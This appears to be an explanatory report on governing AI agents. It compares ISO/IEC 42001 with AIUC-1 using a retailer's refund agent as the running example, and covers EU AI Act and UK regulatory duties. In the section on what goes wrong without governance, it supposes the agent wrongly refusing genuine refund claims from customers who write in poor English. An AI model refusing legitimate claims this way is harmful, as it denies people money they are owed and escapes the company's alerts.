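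IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers more industries. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the work. The study found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. It also found that 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Because every organisation had suffered a breach, the figures probably overstate how common these gaps are among companies in general. Any current comparison should use the newer edition, which IBM published in July 2026.

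EY's findings come closest to measuring technical safeguards and governance side by side. Nearly a quarter of financial firms had inadequate protection against unauthorised access, and 26% lacked sufficient controls to ensure that their AI complied with laws and regulations. These figures don't show how many firms had one but not the other. If 24% lacked access protection, the share with protection but without compliance controls could be anywhere from 2%, if every firm without protection also lacked compliance controls, to 26%, if no firm lacked both.

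Other evidence is opinion. Financial Reporter's *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* describes research by the company Zango in which senior people in UK finance warned that firms are deploying AI faster than they can govern it. Sensiba says the same of its clients, to whom it sells audits.

It is therefore plausible that many companies, especially small software firms outside regulated industries, have good safeguards and no governance programme, but none of these surveys shows this. Researchers could test it by asking each company whether code outside the model enforces its agents' limits and whether it has a list of all its AI systems, then reporting how many companies gave each of the four combinations of answers.

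### Policies without working safeguards

A company can also have committees, policies and named executives but no technical limits on what its agent can do. Suppose the retailer's board approves a $100 refund limit and the legal team puts it in the AI policy, but nobody configures it in the gateway. The agent can still refund $900 for a television. The policy may even make the missing limit harder to notice, because managers who have read it will assume the limit is in force.

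The UK surveys suggest how this can happen. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that, in the 2024 edition, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework and over half had nine or more governance components. Most firms also split accountability between three or more people or bodies. These arrangements do not themselves check a refund against a limit of 100, and when three people are accountable, each may assume that another has checked.

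In 2026, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A contract can entitle a bank to compensation after a wrong payment, but it can't prevent the payment. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports a similar problem in firms that failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

For an agent that moves money, policies without safeguards are the more urgent problem, because losses can start on the first day. Safeguards without governance tend to fail later, when the person who understood them leaves or the agent is given a new tool. Governance can also expose missing safeguards, since internal auditors should eventually find that the $100 refund limit was never configured, but a company can't rely on a refund limit to show that it lacks an internal audit.

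### The two standards compared

Resilient Cyber notes that AIUC publishes crosswalks that match each AIUC-1 requirement to existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. A company preparing for both audits should use AIUC's crosswalk. The comparison below is separate and is based on the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 and the July 2026 release of AIUC-1.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Who covers it |
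|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | AI policy for the organisation (5.2, A.2) | Acceptable use and data policies for the audited system (E010, A001, A002) | Both, at different levels |
| Responsibility | Roles across the organisation (5.3, A.3.2) | An accountable approver for each kind of change (E004) | Both |
| Risk assessment | A repeatable process with criteria for acceptable risk (6.1, 8.2) | A graded list of risks (C001) | Both |
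| Suppliers | Responsibilities and supplier checks (A.10) | Due diligence on model providers (E006) | Both |
| Tests before release | Verification and validation measures that the company defines (A.6.2.4) | Documented tests and sign-off (C002) | Both |
| Logs | Event logs, with contents largely up to the company (A.6.2.8) | Inputs, steps, outputs and all tool calls (E015, D003) | Both, in more detail in AIUC-1 |
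| Limits on tool calls | No specific control | Approved functions, checked values, rate limits and caps (D003) | AIUC-1 |
| Prompt injection and invented facts | Only if the company's own risk assessment leads there | Specific safeguards (B002, D001) | AIUC-1 |
| Outside tests every quarter | None | Attacks, harmful and out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations, tool calls (B001, C010 to C012, D002, D004) | AIUC-1 |
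| Effects on individuals and society | Impact assessment (6.1.4, A.5) | No equivalent assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Staff and money | Resources and competence (7.1, 7.2) | No equivalent | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Employees' concerns | A way to report them (A.3.3) | No equivalent | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Internal audit and management review | Both at planned intervals (9.2, 9.3) | A quarterly internal review of decisions (E008) | Mainly ISO/IEC 42001 |

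The International Organization for Standardization sells the full text of its standard, but AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) is free and lists many of the Annex A controls by name.

The two standards overlap mostly in documentation. A company can reuse its supplier checks and its record of who approves changes, which is consistent with Sensiba's view that they overlap particularly in governance and data security. But it can't use an AI policy to show that the gateway blocks a $150 refund.

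ISO/IEC 42001 requires an inventory of all a company's AI less clearly than people often assume. The final draft of the standard has no separate item for an inventory, so NIST's crosswalk between its AI risk framework and that draft matches the framework's inventory item to guidance on documenting data, tools, computing and people. A company also chooses the scope of its management system, so an agent in a department outside that scope may appear on no list. In practice, a company that takes the standard seriously will make a list, because it is hard to assess AI risks across an organisation without one. AIUC-1 requires even less, because the audit starts from a system that someone has already named.

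The organisation must also decide whether to deploy an agent, weighing the remaining risk against its risk appetite (the risk it is willing to accept). AIUC asked the FSB for a case study of a deployment that an institution restricted, delayed or rejected. AIUC-1 requires sign-off before release, but by then the person signing usually has a finished agent and a launch date to meet. An impact assessment can come early enough for the organisation to decide against building the agent.

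An appendix to AIUC's submission, which matches AIUC-1 controls to the FSB's draft practices, shows that the standard covers little of what an organisation's leaders need to decide. For strategic direction and oversight, it lists the risk taxonomy, change approvals, internal reviews, the acceptable use policy and the legal review, plus quality objectives if the company selects the optional E013. These records are useful, but a board could have all of them for a refund agent and still not know whether the company should use agents to refuse claims or hire staff.

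### What goes wrong without governance

**Alerts nobody owns.** The retailer's alert for 17 refunds in an hour goes to the engineer who built the agent. When the engineer leaves, the company closes their email account, and nobody reads the alerts. Every technical test still passes because the alert still goes off. A fault that starts at 18:00 on a Friday and goes unnoticed until 09:00 on Monday lasts 63 hours, for a maximum loss of $100 × 20 × 63 = $126,000.

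**No one has authority to change the limits.** In the first week of January, legitimate requests reach the limit of 20 refunds an hour by mid-morning. The customer-service manager wants a higher limit, the engineer doesn't feel authorised to approve one, and finance doesn't know the limit exists. Customers may wait for days while they work out who decides. Or the engineer may quietly raise the limit to 200 and forget to lower it again, raising the maximum overnight loss from $24,000 to $240,000. The gateway enforces the configured limit in both cases.

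The retailer's safeguards don't cover agents that nobody has listed. For example, the marketing team might buy a second agent that sends $50 vouchers to unhappy customers, with its own connection to the voucher system and no hourly limit. If it wrongly sent 500 vouchers overnight, the company would lose $25,000, more than the refund agent's maximum. The retailer can look for such agents in its cloud bills, software subscriptions, expense claims and lists of service accounts. It will probably find more by messaging all staff and promising not to punish anyone.

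The retailer's alerts and limits cover only the refunds that the agent pays. If the agent too often refuses genuine claims from people who write in poor English, the company saves money and no alert goes off. An impact assessment should identify this risk before launch, because it considers who could be worse off, including people who never complain. The Paypers reports that the FCA gave excluding vulnerable consumers by default as an example of poor practice. In one of the better examples, a firm kept an up-to-date list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser.

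*ISO 42001 as the governance foundation for agentic AI*, from the compliance company Speeki, similarly argues that oversight checkpoints, tested shutdown procedures and the reporting of near misses are not technically complex but all depend on the organisation's commitment. This is largely right about ownership, though a checkpoint between a model and a payment system takes real engineering, as the gateway's rules and limits show.

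### A minimum for the refund agent

AIUC-1's own governance requirements are mainly C001, E001 to E004, E008, E010 and E012. The retailer can write the documents they call for in a few pages. It should also add a list of its AI systems, a decision on deployment and a yearly independent check, because AIUC-1 largely leaves these out. The hours below are rough guesses for a company with one agent of this kind.

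| Item | The retailer's version | In AIUC-1? | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all AI systems | Name, owner, tools, data and status of each one, compared monthly with bills and service accounts | No | 12 |
| Deployment decision | Two pages on the benefit, who could be harmed and why the remaining risk is acceptable, signed by a director who didn't build the agent | Only sign-off after tests (C002) | 8 |
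| Risk list | Wrong refunds, wrong refusals, data leaks and invented policies, each with a severity level | C001 | 4 |
| Change approvals | A list of changes that need approval, with a named approver and a record of each decision | E004 | 12 |
| Failure plans | The three compulsory plans and one for wrong actions | E001 to E003, except the last plan | 6 |
| Acceptable use | A short notice to users on prohibited behaviour, with a message when they break the rules | E010 | 2 |
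| Legal duties | A list of the laws that apply and how the retailer complies, reviewed twice a year | E012 | 6 |
| Quarterly review | Three people spend two hours on decisions, incidents and open repairs | E008 | 24 |
| Independent check | Someone who didn't build the agent spends two days comparing these documents with the live system | No | 16 |

The total is 90 hours, a little over two working weeks, excluding the time to build the detection tools that E010 also requires. The status column in the list of systems can use the terms that AIUC suggested to the FSB: approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. "Retired" is worth including because an agent that nobody uses may still have a working payment credential.

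The most useful page is probably the one that states who may decide what.

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent or lower a limit | The engineer on call or the customer-service manager, without asking anyone |
| Raise a limit for up to seven days | The agent's owner, after telling finance |
| Raise a limit permanently | The agent's owner and the head of finance together |
| Add a tool or replace the model | The agent's owner, after the relevant tests |
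| Restart after an incident | The agent's owner, or a named deputy |
| Accept the remaining risk, or retire the agent | The director who approved the deployment |

More people can tighten the limits than loosen them. The gateway should end temporary increases automatically. Each role needs a deputy, and the company should update the page whenever one of these people leaves.

A bank needs considerably more. For material or high-risk uses, AIUC recommends that the deploying team make the case for the agent, a separate function challenge the evidence, and internal audit or an equivalent function check whether the controls work. The retailer can't staff three departments for one agent, but it can make sure that whoever approves the agent didn't build it.

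### Which certificate to seek first

Sigman says companies with a mature governance programme may be better off seeking ISO/IEC 42001 first and then adding the technical safeguards for AIUC-1. Those with mature safeguards but no formal programme may be better off starting with AIUC-1. Schellman sells both audits, so it has no obvious reason to prefer one order, but it has a reason to recommend both certificates.

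The rule is a sensible way to get a certificate quickly. A company that already has the gateway, filters and logs mainly needs to produce documents for AIUC-1, while ISO/IEC 42001 would require it to build a management system and run it long enough to complete an internal audit and a management review. The company also benefits from outside testing, which may show that its safeguards are weaker than it thought. The rule would suit a small vendor whose one important customer wants evidence about one agent.

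The rule is less convincing as a way to reduce risk, because a company that follows it gets the certificate it needs least. A bank with experienced committees and an untested payment agent would learn more from AIUC-1's attack tests than from an audit of its committees. A software company that sets excellent limits on its agents but has no list of the 30 it runs would learn more from building a management system. Schellman also partly undermines the distinction in its article by writing that companies get the most from an AIUC-1 assessment if they arrive with clear documentation, a defined owner for each deployment and an existing monitoring process. A company with all of that already has much of the minimum governance described above.

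The order in which companies have earned their certificates doesn't show which should come first. UiPath and Fieldguide both had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before AIUC-1, and Schellman audited UiPath for both. But ISO/IEC 42001 appeared 19 months before AIUC-1 launched, so early adopters could hardly have chosen the other order. Both companies also sell software to large organisations and can afford two certificates, so their example is a poor guide for a small firm.

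Sensiba, which also sells both audits, suggests pursuing the certifications in parallel to save work on overlapping controls, which makes sense for a company that has already decided to get both. The Professions Cloud describes another option for software vendors, a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering. With it, a company that already has SOC 2 reports can add assurance about its agents without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

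For the retailer, the best choice is probably neither certificate, because its agent serves its own shoppers, who are unlikely to ask for one. The retailer would do better to spend the money on an outside tester and the 90 hours of governance. If it later sells the agent to other shops, those customers will want independent evidence about that product, and AIUC-1 should come first. If it also starts using AI in hiring, pricing and credit, it will need an organisation-wide programme, whether or not that programme is certified.

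### Where the law decides

A governance programme is compulsory for high-risk AI in the European Union. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system that covers 13 subjects, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting, resources and accountability. A provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider may adapt the quality management system to the size of the organisation but can't leave it out.

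Handling refunds isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. If the retailer also let its refund agent assess customers' creditworthiness before offering instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk, because that use is on the list. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk too. Adding a single tool can therefore create a legal duty to have a management system, which is a good reason to make the legal review part of approving changes.

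The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A vendor of hiring agents has almost a year left, which isn't long for a company with no governance programme.

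EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI according to its own objectives and risk criteria, whereas the AI Act sets out what a provider must do to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful preparation but doesn't prove compliance with Article 17. Following a European standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a provider should check the status of EN 18286 before relying on it.

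An AIUC-1 certificate is further from what Article 17 requires, because E013, the requirement for a quality management system, is optional. E013's core controls cover quality objectives, change management, defect tracking and monitoring after release, which resemble parts of what Article 17 requires. Procedures for communicating with regulators are supplemental. A vendor of high-risk agents that seeks AIUC-1 certification should select E013, but should still check its quality management system against each subject in Article 17.

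The UK has no equivalent rule for AI, but financial firms there can't rely on safeguards alone either. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's position that existing rules apply and that firms can't pass responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, and in a speech on 19 October 2026 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that adding governance after deployment was the wrong way round, according to Legal 500. No FCA rule requires a bank to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a bank with no accountable manager would have a problem with its regulator even if its payment gateway were excellent.

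Retailers have lighter duties, but they still need someone to carry them out. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority updated its guidance on AI agents and consumer law on 30 October 2026. Legal 500 summarises it as advising businesses to train and test agents to respect consumer rights, maintain regular human oversight and correct problems promptly. Businesses should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if this could affect their decisions. A business remains responsible for what its agent does even if another company supplied it. A UK retailer that buys a certified refund agent therefore still needs an employee whose job includes checking whether the agent refuses refunds that customers are legally owed.
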